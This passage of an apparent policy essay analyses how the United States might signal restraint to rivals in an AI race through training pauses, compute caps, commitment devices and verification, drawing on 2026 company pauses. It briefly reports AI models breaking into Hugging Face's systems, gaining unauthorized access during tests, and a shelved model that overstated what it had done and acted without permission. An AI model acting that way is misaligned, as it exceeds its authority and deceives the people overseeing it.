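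Suppose a greedy state thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning an open race. If a short halt would lull its rival and raise that chance to 80 percent, it will halt. If a longer halt would cut the chance to 50 percent, even with the rival lulled, it will refuse. The size of the prize doesn't affect either choice, because the state is comparing chances of winning the same prize. Giving up some of a lead can therefore remain an informative signal however large the prize is, while giving up money may not.

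However, the longer halt also leaves a benign state more exposed, and the state can tolerate less exposure when the advantage at stake is larger. A state that signals by giving up some of its lead largely avoids the power shift problem, but the signal may be too dangerous to send.

### When intentions change

Patell and Guest also calculate how much risk a receiver can accept that a benign sender will turn greedy before it gains its advantage. The receiver will hold off from war only if the chance of this is no more than the cost of war divided by the cost of being exploited. If exploitation would be ten times as bad as war, the receiver can accept a 10 percent chance; if a hundred times as bad, only 1 percent. A sender with a 5 percent chance of turning greedy each year has about a 19 percent chance of doing so within four years.

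This limit matters most when the receiver relies on the sender's character. If the penalty for exploitation is larger than the prize, even a greedy successor should refrain, unless it wants dominance more than its designers allowed for.

Laws and procedures can outlast the leaders who made them, so Patell and Guest suggest using them to support a promise. Congress could require presidents to consult it before using force, which would make a surprise attack more politically damaging. Such a law would need careful drafting, because an attack by AI-derived weapons might involve no troops and be over in days. A 2014 bill on war powers, for example, covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" that were expected to last more than a week. Congress could also repeal the law later, so it would slow a change of policy without ruling one out.

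The United States could put something more concrete at stake by depositing assets with a third party and forfeiting them if it broke its promise. If the assets were due back on a fixed date, a greedy government could wait until then to break it. Patell and Guest therefore suggest that the United States house many AI chips in a country over which it has little control and keep using them remotely. A benign government would give up little as long as the host country behaved, and the host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise.

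The right size for such a deposit is hard to set, because one large enough to deter a greedy state may be politically impossible. A state with overwhelming power might also take the chips back by force, unless the host destroyed them as soon as it saw an attack begin.

### Making exploitation impossible

Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for an action that makes it very hard or impossible for a state to threaten its rivals' survival later. Such a guarantee would reassure a rival whether the sender was benign or hostile, so the rival would not have to judge the sender's motives. It could be irreversible and yet cost a benign state little, if that state had no use for the abilities it gave up.

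The guarantee might be that AI systems lack a dangerous ability, such as carrying out devastating cyberattacks, or that they refuse to help with such attacks even when their operators ask. Developers cannot provide either guarantee today with the necessary confidence. They cannot make models refuse reliably, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals.

A rival would also need proof that the known systems have these restrictions and that no secret systems exist. Even a harmless-looking research model might invent something the military could use, or help build a successor without the restrictions. A mechanism that carried the restrictions into each new generation might prevent such a successor, but it could also make dangerous mistakes impossible to correct.

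Weapons raise similar problems. Patell and Guest discuss active shields, an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler for weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. A rival would have to believe that the owner could not remove the limits or fake an attack to trigger the weapons. Shields would also have to make up enough of the arsenal that the owner could not attack with the remaining weapons. A simpler limit, such as a missile that disables itself inside a rival's airspace, would be easier to check because the missile would only need to detect its own location.

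A promise to build more slowly is even harder to make irreversible than a promise to give up a particular weapon, because a state that slows down can usually speed up again.

### How much a rival's doubt helps

Patell and Guest accept that their measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and abuse it, but they argue that few governments will be that certain. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, or that the United States would use it for destruction. The measures then only have to reduce the perceived danger below the level at which the rival would go to war.

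Suppose exploitation would be ten times as bad as war, so the receiver will tolerate up to a 10 percent chance of exploitation. The receiver thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50 percent chance that the sender will get it. The receiver will then hold off if it thinks the chance that the sender would exploit the advantage is 40 percent or less. If it were certain that the sender would get the advantage, that limit would be 10 percent. If exploitation would be a hundred times as bad as war, the two limits fall to 4 percent and 1 percent. Doubt about the advantage makes the limit four times as high in both cases, which makes reassurance easier, but 4 percent is still a very demanding standard.

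But doubt does not make an uninformative signal informative. Suppose the sender also sees only a one-in-four chance of gaining the advantage. With the earlier payoffs, a greedy sender would accept a sunk cost of up to 32.5, down from 70. A benign sender would still accept only up to 20, so the signal would not separate them.

The receiver's doubt helps a slowdown in another way. A government that is unsure whether falling behind in AI would be disastrous has less to fear from slowing down, so it needs less trust in its rival before it does.

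This argument rests on real disagreement. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, contributors differ over whether AI that matches people across most mental work would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive abilities more widely. Patell and Guest add that a rival which expects to catch up needs a promise to last only until then. But doubt may fade as AI improves, and some signals could make it fade faster. Patell and Guest concede that new rules for secret weapons programs might suggest that AI-derived weapons are coming, and so intensify the competition or even help provoke the preventive war the rules were meant to avoid.

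## Pausing a training run

A government that wants to show restraint could order its developers to halt their largest training runs, and could let them restart the next day. How much a rival learns from the halt depends on how much the halt has cost by the time the rival has to act, and how much of that cost the rival can observe.

### What a pause costs

Idle chip time is the easiest cost to calculate. Suppose a state halts a run on 100,000 chips that would each rent for $2 to $3 an hour. If the chips stand idle, the state wastes $4.8 million to $7.2 million a day. Rental prices change quickly, and every extra dollar per hour would add $2.4 million a day. These figures are an upper limit on the hardware cost, because rental prices also cover the owner's profit and the electricity, much of which idle chips do not use.

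Even at that ceiling, leaving 100,000 chips idle for six weeks would waste only $200 million to $300 million. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), the company had just raised $81 billion on the stock market when it announced a six-week training delay in November 2026. The idle chips would have cost it less than half a percent of that sum.

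A pause also delays revenue. If a new model would bring in $500 million a month more than the old one, a six-week delay postpones about $700 million. The developer loses customers for good only if a competitor offers something better in the meantime, a risk companies watch closely. A government running its own project doesn't face this risk because it has no customers.

Investors may even reward a pause. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. The delay may not have caused the rise, since rumors of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend. But for a company worth a trillion dollars, a 7 percent rise adds $70 billion, hundreds of times what the idle chips would cost.

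The lead a state loses by pausing still matters most to a foreign rival, since a greedy state would willingly spend a few hundred million dollars on a deception.

### Why the chips seldom stand idle

A developer that pauses one run can use the chips for other work, such as serving customers or testing ideas on small models. The pause then costs only the difference in value between the run and the work that replaces it. If that work is worth 80 percent as much as the run, the hardware cost of a six-week pause falls to between $40 million and $60 million.

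OpenAI redirected its work in this way in August 2026. It disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, but smaller-scale training and testing continued.

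Redirecting chips to other work during a pause saves money and preserves some of the lead over competitors. Small experiments can find better training methods, which make the big run more productive when it starts. If progress continues at half the usual pace through this other work, each month of pause shortens the lead by only half a month.

A developer that repairs its training tasks during a pause can also recover some of the lost time, because it restarts with better tasks. In April 2026, Anthropic imposed a freeze of about a month on all changes to the practice tasks it uses for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks and put those back into use only after fixing them.

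A greedy state, like a benign one, needs models that obey it and computers that its enemies cannot break into, so it might well pause training for repairs without meaning to reassure a rival.

### Only the cost already paid counts

The example state in the earlier range test had a nine-month lead. A suitable step had to reduce that lead by more than four months (the expected gain from mimicry) but no more than six (the most the state could safely lose). The table applies this test to three pauses and assumes that the rival watches the whole pause before deciding how to respond. The dollar figures apply only if 100,000 chips stand idle throughout.

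| Length of pause | Cost of idle chips | Lead lost if all work stops | Lead lost if other work keeps half the usual pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | $67–101 million | About 0.5 months: too small | About 0.25 months: too small |
| Three months | $430–650 million | 3 months: too small | 1.5 months: too small |
| Nine months | $1.3–1.9 billion | 9 months: too dangerous | 4.5 months: convincing and safe |

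A nine-month pause would eliminate the state's lead if all work stopped, but it would be about right if other work continued at half pace. A rival can therefore learn little from the length of a pause unless it also knows what the developer is doing with its chips and staff.

The bigger problem is that the rival may have to respond before the pause ends. A greedy sender could announce a nine-month pause while planning to restart as soon as its rival relaxed. Suppose all work stops and the rival slows down after two months. The sender has only promised the remaining seven months, so it has given up two months of lead for an expected gain of four.

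How much the rival can learn therefore depends on its deadlines. Suppose it must choose in three months whether to start a large run of its own. By then a full halt has set the sender back three months, a delay a greedy state would also have accepted. If the rival can wait five months, the delay has passed the four-month mark and the pause is good evidence that the sender is not greedy. If the sender's other work continues at half pace, the rival has to wait more than eight months for the same assurance.

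The evidence usually builds up gradually, because greedy states differ in how much they would gain from being believed. Suppose those gains are spread evenly between 4 and 16 months of lead, and a greedy sender still sees a 50 percent chance that its rival is benign. Every greedy state would then be willing to pause for up to two months, so a receiver that began with a 30 percent estimate that the sender was benign should not change it after a two-month full halt. The estimate should rise to 34 percent after three months, 46 percent after five and 56 percent after six. Under the milder payoffs, a benign rival holds back once its estimate reaches 50 percent, which takes about five and a half months. By then the sender is within weeks of the most it can safely lose.

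Waiting also suits the rival, which gains a month on the sender for every month it watches, so a greedy rival would wait forever. The sender needs to decide beforehand when it will restart if nothing happens, which in the example means no later than the end of the sixth month. Reversibility helps here because a state that can restart quickly can risk letting its losses grow large enough to be informative.

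### What a rival can see

Public release dates are a poor guide to training. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. A six-week halt could easily go unnoticed in a gap that long. A late release may also have nothing to do with a halt. OpenAI's Astra model came out some weeks late in 2026, and a company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that this was partly because of the August pause and partly because of extra safety checks. Outsiders could not have separated the two causes from the release date alone.

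Companies' own statements often come too late to help. On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's position that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. A foreign government relying on public information in mid-August would have been wrong about which companies were holding back.

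Staff could expose a fake pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's November announcement on the forum LessWrong. One commenter there asked whether the company had just reached a natural gap between runs. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle if Anthropic used the announcement as cover for racing ahead. That is plausible at a company where many employees have publicly asked for a slower pace. Whistleblowing is a much weaker check on a secret government laboratory, whose staff could go to prison for talking.

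Evaluators placed inside a company can see far more. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has six employees working in Anthropic's offices with the company's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow the company's decisions and speak directly to employees. An evaluator with that access should be able to tell a real pause from a gap in the schedule.

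A foreign government, however, gets only what the evaluators may publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the things the company cannot share publicly because they are commercially sensitive. That information would show whether a run had stopped. The problem is hard to avoid, because a detailed account of how a developer uses its chips also helps its competitors.

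This has already limited what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. METR freely shared its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on them, which gives readers some protection. But the Chinese government would still have to trust an American nonprofit's judgment without seeing most of the evidence behind it. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

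A company's unreleased models are the hardest thing for a rival to judge. They can keep improving during a pause in releases and can help researchers build the next generation. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. Its chief executive has proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the industry. If researchers can keep using the previous model during a 14-day wait, the company gives up only two weeks of the new model's advantage over the old one. Outsiders would have no way to see whether the company had kept to the wait.

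### Pausing after an accident

The August pauses followed a series of security failures. During an internal test in July, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests run by outside organizations. OpenAI used its pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It estimated that the monitoring would take about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The company said meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

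These were real losses, but a foreign government could learn little from them about American intentions. Any developer whose models had broken into another company would want to fix the problem, including one working for a greedy state. OpenAI also had private reasons to pause. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause.

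Two weeks would also be far too short for the example state, even if OpenAI had stopped all its work. Continuing to hold its largest run could have cost OpenAI more, but outsiders did not know how much its smaller-scale work offset that cost.

In a statement quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until developers agreed on shared safety standards. If that happened, a single pause would reveal even less about a developer's motives, because other developers would be pausing too, and a refusal to pause would stand out more.

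### Amodei's plan and the six-week delay

In September, Amodei put forward a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had become much better at helping to build its own successors, and he had concluded from the Hugging Face attack that a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He hoped that slowing down might allow an extra year or two to make models safer.

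The plan has three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

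Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take the time they needed to make their models safe, and evaluators would confirm that they had. He also argued that a coordinated pace would let developers take this time without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead.

A slowdown that keeps the United States' lead intact may be a sensible way to reduce accidents, but it makes the plan a weak signal to China, because a greedy United States would also have good reason to support it. Independent evaluators are more useful for reassurance, because a later pause will be easier to believe if they are already inside the company.

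Anthropic went further, delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described the delay on November 30, along with proposals for legislation. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend, and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

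He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is true against an American competitor, but according to the same passage, which StanislavKrym quoted in full, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about 1.4 months, or roughly an eighth to a quarter of such a lead, while the example state would have to give up more than four months.

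The delay could be informative to a government that thought the United States would gain very little from deception. If the odds of meeting a benign rival were even, losing 1.4 months would deter a greedy sender that stood to gain less than 2.8 months from being believed. Few people who expect AI to decide the balance of power would put the gain that low.

Anthropic probably lost less than six weeks of its lead. AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026), a summary of other outlets' coverage, cites a TechCrunch report that smaller internal research and development would continue. If that work kept progress at half the usual pace, the delay would shorten the lead by about three weeks.

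Anthropic also made changes that could slow it for longer. Nolan reported that it had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, mainly from teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had separately paused the general release of new advanced models. Losing experienced researchers from model-building may reduce Anthropic's lead more than a six-week delay would, though outsiders can't easily tell how much. Anthropic could also move the staff back to their previous work.

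Critics who know the company well were not fully persuaded. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic was still racing to superintelligence, and that it sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when that puts it at a disadvantage. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought a fake pause unlikely for now, since Anthropic would lose trust for little gain, except in the last few months before superintelligence. A rival government has the same worry about a greedy state that is willing to wait before cheating.

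### A model withheld from sale

In late September, OpenAI scrapped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to a Reuters story published by CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

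The Journal's report, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), gave more detailed reasons. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking users for permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

OpenAI gave up sales by shelving a model that was nearly ready, though it still had new products to sell. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other GPT-6 models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It lost little, if any, of its lead, because it had already trained the model and learned what it could from the training. Zeff reported that the company would now work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be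 even more capable.

A foreign government could reasonably see the decision as quality control. No owner, not even a greedy state, would want to depend on an AI system that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions. The decision is evidence that OpenAI will give up some revenue for safety, which matters to its customers and regulators, but it gives that government almost no evidence about how the United States would use a lead.

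### Whether a company can speak for a state

When a single company pauses training, its country may fall behind much less than the company does. A country's lead depends on its best developer, and if that developer stops, the next one soon takes its place. Suppose the leading American company is two months ahead of the second. If the leader halts for nine months and the second keeps working at the usual pace, the second catches up after two months and then carries the American frontier forward. The pause sets the company back nine months but shortens the country's lead over China by only two. If the company that pauses was not in front, the country's lead does not shrink at all.

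This limit applies however long the company waits. In the example, one company's pause could use up more than four months of the national lead only if that company was more than four months ahead of every domestic competitor. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

A company may also withhold a model from the public while its government uses it. When OpenAI limited the release of Astra in September because of its hacking abilities, the small group with access included the US government, according to Fortune. Although customers might see such a release as cautious, a rival government would see that it lacked a dangerous capability the US government had.

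A rival could conclude from Anthropic's ties to the US government that the company's restraint lasts only as long as the government allows. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, described reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations. It also noted that the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Some Chinese analysts have also doubted the company's own motives, and one analysis from Fudan University treats its safety campaign as a way to strengthen its market position.

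Company pauses can still be useful to a government that later wants to reassure a rival. They show how to stop a large run and restart it safely, and they let evaluators practice checking a halt. They may also make it politically easier for a government to require one. Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company from pacing across the field, which it says needs coordination between government and industry and should be "legible and verifiable". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, similarly called for predictable and verifiable pacing in place of ad hoc decisions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

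For a pause to serve as a signal by itself, a government would have to impose it on all its leading developers at once, including any secret projects, and keep it in force long enough for the country's lead to shrink. It would also have to limit what else developers could use their chips for during the pause, and give the rival some way to check compliance.

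## Capping compute or capability

A cap lets developers keep working but limits the size or ability of what they build. A government could limit the compute in any one training run, the total compute in the country, or the measured ability of finished models.

| Limit on | What it costs the sender | How fast the sender can lift it | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | The runs that would have exceeded the limit | In a day, though a bigger run then takes months | Almost nothing without access to developers' records |
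| A country's total compute | Some mix of training, experiments and services | In a day if the chips still exist, much longer if they do not | Large sites, power supply and chip sales |
| Measured ability | The use of any model above the limit | In a day if a stronger model already exists | Test results, given access to the models |

A per-run cap is the narrowest kind, since developers can still serve customers, run thousands of small experiments and train several models side by side. A national cap forces them to choose among those uses and takes chips away from work that nobody considers dangerous, such as medical research.

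Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to avoid this by restricting only the compute that companies spend on improving AI capabilities. Their definition has to slow progress even if companies relabel their work to escape it, so they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that improves capabilities. They acknowledge that counting everything an AI company does would be simpler and still meet their requirements. A suspicious rival might well prefer the simpler rule, because the rival could count chips without judging what they were for.

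### A cap informs only if it binds

A cap binds if it stops developers from doing something they would otherwise do. One obvious level for a per-run cap is 10²⁶ operations, because AI laws in California and New York already use that number to define frontier models. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 100,000 of these chips for about a month and cost $140 million to $210 million in chip rental.

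In December 2026, Anthropic published figures showing that this limit would hardly have affected it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer (Kaplan 2026), reports that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many used far fewer. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 covered the figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any single run, even with no limit on the pace of its research. A greedy American government could therefore have imposed the cap while giving up little.

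A rival might still have been impressed, because outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic used. An analyst in Beijing who relied on public estimates would have thought the cap required a large sacrifice when it required little. Secrecy about training compute makes mimicry easier, and a benign state that wants credit for a cap has to show how large its training runs would have been without it.

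In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov noted that the statement covered only "most" models and guessed that Anthropic's strongest had exceeded the limit. If so, the cap would have restricted Anthropic somewhat, but a rival would need figures for those models to know how much.

Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for regulation from 10²⁶ training operations to 10²⁵. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that cofounder Sam McCandlish said the higher threshold could miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. The lower threshold would decide which developers have legal duties and would not forbid larger runs. McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two numbers. If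 a government turned the same number into a cap, the developers with the best methods could build the most capable models under it. An equal cap on operations is therefore a smaller sacrifice for a state whose lead comes from better methods than for one whose lead comes from more chips.

### How better methods loosen a cap

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, developers would make up for a tenfold cut in compute in about 15 months (log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.29 years).

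The calculation assumes that the cap doesn't slow the search for better methods. That is plausible for a per-run cap, which doesn't restrict small experiments. It is less plausible for a national cap, because developers need compute to run the experiments that produce better methods, as Anthropic's *2028* (2026) points out. If a sixfold improvement took two years instead of one, recovery would take 31 months. But McCandlish expects AI to speed up this research, and a tenfold yearly improvement would shorten recovery to 12 months.

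It also assumes that new methods work as well in small runs as in large ones, and that a single number can represent a model's ability. "Making up" the cut only means reaching the ability the state could have had on the day it accepted the cap. A rival without a cap would have advanced further in those 15 months.

A government could keep a cap equally strict by lowering it every year. The table shows how far the limit would have to fall if methods improved sixfold a year, and how long a modest facility with 10,000 H100 chips would take to complete a run at that limit.

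| Time since the cap began | Limit needed | Time for 10,000 chips to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10²⁶ operations | 290 days |
| One year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 48 days |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 8 days |

After two years, a facility of this size could break the cap in little more than a week. If the sender keeps the cap unchanged, complying with it gradually stops requiring any sacrifice, but if the sender lowers it, the rival has to look for ever smaller training runs.

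### How much compute the United States could give up

The United States has far more compute than China, but estimates of the gap measure different things. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, compared two data centers. It found that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Another Epoch analysis, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), estimated that Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much total compute as Huawei. Anthropic, which lobbies for tighter limits on chip sales to China, cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened those limits.

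Comparisons of Chinese and American chipmakers leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which draws on the South China Morning Post, rented foreign capacity gives China the equivalent of 1 million H100 chips in 2026 and will give it 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A cap on a country's total compute would have to count these chips too.

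If the 11-fold figure is right, the United States could halve its compute and still have 5.5 times as much as China. If methods improve sixfold a year, the halving would set its progress back by 4.6 months. That is within the example state's range of four to six months, so the cut would suit that state.

But that conversion probably overstates how much lead compute provides. By the same arithmetic, 11 times as much compute should give a lead of 16 months, well above the 6 to 12 months that Amodei says the American lead rarely exceeds. Anthropic attributes the shortfall to loopholes in export controls and to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. If an 11-fold advantage yields only nine months of lead, halving compute shortens the lead by about two and a half months, which is too little to deter a greedy sender in the example. The state would have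 to cut its compute to between a third and a fifth of its current level. Estimates of the necessary cut therefore vary widely, even before planners try to guess what a rival would gain from deception.

Ordinary safety rules fall far below this range. The blogger Scott Alexander estimated that they would reduce the United States' advantage over China by only 1 to 2 percent. With 11 times China's compute, the country would still have about 10.8 times as much, and the difference is worth two to four days of progress. If his estimate is right, it answers the fear he was arguing against, that regulation would lose the race. But it also means that a greedy government could adopt the same rules and give up very little. The rules may be well worth having for safety, but China would learn little from them about how the United States means to use its lead.

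If both countries agreed to an equal national cap at China's present level, the United States would have to give up ten-elevenths of its compute, while China would give up none. The United States could then infer nothing about China's intentions from its acceptance, since any Chinese government would welcome such terms. Both countries would lose compute under an equal percentage cut, but China would start from a weaker position and could probably bear less of a loss.

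### A rule or a dismantled data center

If the United States switched off half of its AI chips and left them in place, the next president could order them back on. The country could then recover much of the lost progress in the time it takes to complete one large training run.

If the United States dismantled the data centers and destroyed the chips, a later government would need new buildings, power connections and hardware. If rebuilding took 18 months, China would have that long to respond after seeing construction begin, so it would have less need to guess what the next president wanted. The chips have to be destroyed too, because their owner could otherwise install them somewhere else. They also have to be modern, since scrapping chips that were due for replacement costs almost nothing.

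A government could instead stop new construction. This wastes no equipment, but the evidence comes slowly, and an empty site is ambiguous because the owner may be showing restraint or may have failed to get enough electricity.

These lasting measures can be dangerous even for a country with a large advantage. Suppose China's total compute grew 2.8-fold a year, roughly the growth that ServerNews reports for its rented capacity, while the United States froze its own. An 11-fold American advantage would disappear in about 28 months, or about 20 if the United States had first dismantled half of its compute. Since rebuilding takes 18 months in this example, the United States would have to start rebuilding two months into the freeze to be sure of staying ahead.

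That is a pessimistic case. Cottier and Bye expect Huawei's Inner Mongolia site to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028, and Somala and Bye think Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. The faster growth comes from chips in foreign data centers, which the United States and its partners may be able to cut off. But if the American government relied on cutting China off as a safeguard, it would undermine the reassurance it was trying to provide.

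A mixed version may suit a cautious sender better. It could switch off some chips under a rule that lets it turn them back on if China races ahead, and dismantle a smaller share that it could do without permanently. China should then treat the switched-off chips much like a pause, counting only the months already lost, and give fuller weight to the dismantled ones.

### Counting another country's chips

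A rival checking a compute cap can start with chip sales. Only a few companies design and manufacture the most advanced AI chips, so their records show roughly how many exist and who first bought them. The records are less helpful for tracking smuggled chips or chips that a country makes itself.

Electricity gives a second estimate, because chips need power and cooling, and the equipment for both is hard to hide at a big site. Cottier and Bye used satellite images and public documents to estimate that the AI equipment at Huawei's Inner Mongolia campus could draw up to 286 megawatts. Power use only indicates how many chips a site could run, so they had to rely on Huawei's own documents about the servers to judge what the chips were for.

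Inspectors inside a data center could count the chips and examine records of their use, but they would still have trouble telling some kinds of work apart. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model spends much of its time producing attempts at a task, which looks a lot like answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need to distinguish training from customer use to enforce a per-run cap, but not to enforce a rule on total compute.

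Small sites are even harder. Ten thousand H100 chips and their servers draw about 13 megawatts, less than a twentieth of the Inner Mongolia figure, and could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in under ten months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, called for the world to have the option of slowing down. But it also warned, as 龙 reports in *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发*, that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment, and that whoever secretly carries on while others pause may inherit the lead.

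Arms inspectors measure how much such cheating matters by breakout time, which is how long a state would need, after deciding to break a limit, to get the weapon the limit was meant to prevent. Producing a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,000 units of enrichment work. The 2015 nuclear deal left Iran with about 5,000 working centrifuges, each able to do roughly one unit a year. Together with a limit on Iran's stock of partly enriched uranium, this gave a breakout time of about a year.

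An AI equivalent of breakout time would be the number of operations needed to train a dangerous model divided by the number a state's chips can perform in a day. Suppose the model takes 10²⁷ operations and the state has 100,000 H100 chips. Its breakout time is about 290 days. If training methods become six times as efficient over the next year, that falls to 48 days without the state adding any chips. If inspectors have also missed another 100,000 chips, it falls to 24 days.

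Uranium inspectors don't have this problem, because the amount of material needed for a given bomb design does not shrink sixfold a year. They also know what they are trying to prevent, whereas nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a model that gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage. A state that has already trained such a model, or stolen a copy, has a breakout time close to zero.

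Under the Plan A proposal, developers would share their training methods openly because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. backslashN started a thread about the proposal, worried that clusters too small to monitor might soon be dangerous, if they are not already. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require, and that the strongest models may still need more than 10²⁶ operations even with recent improvements. Neither comment is an official estimate, but a government would have to settle the same disagreement to decide how much restraint it could safely offer.

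### OpenAI's proposed capability limits

If compute is becoming a poor guide to ability, a government could try to limit ability itself. OpenAI proposed this kind of limit to other companies in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability for every possible next word fragment. A model that always gave the correct fragment a one-in-two chance would have a perplexity of 2, and better models have lower perplexity. Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, called the loss.

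Companies would agree on common limits, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it could monitor and understand its models well enough to meet a stated milestone. Perplexity is an attractive measure for these limits because it sums up a broad range of abilities in one number, and developers can measure it after pretraining, before reinforcement learning makes the model more dangerous. It may also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test.

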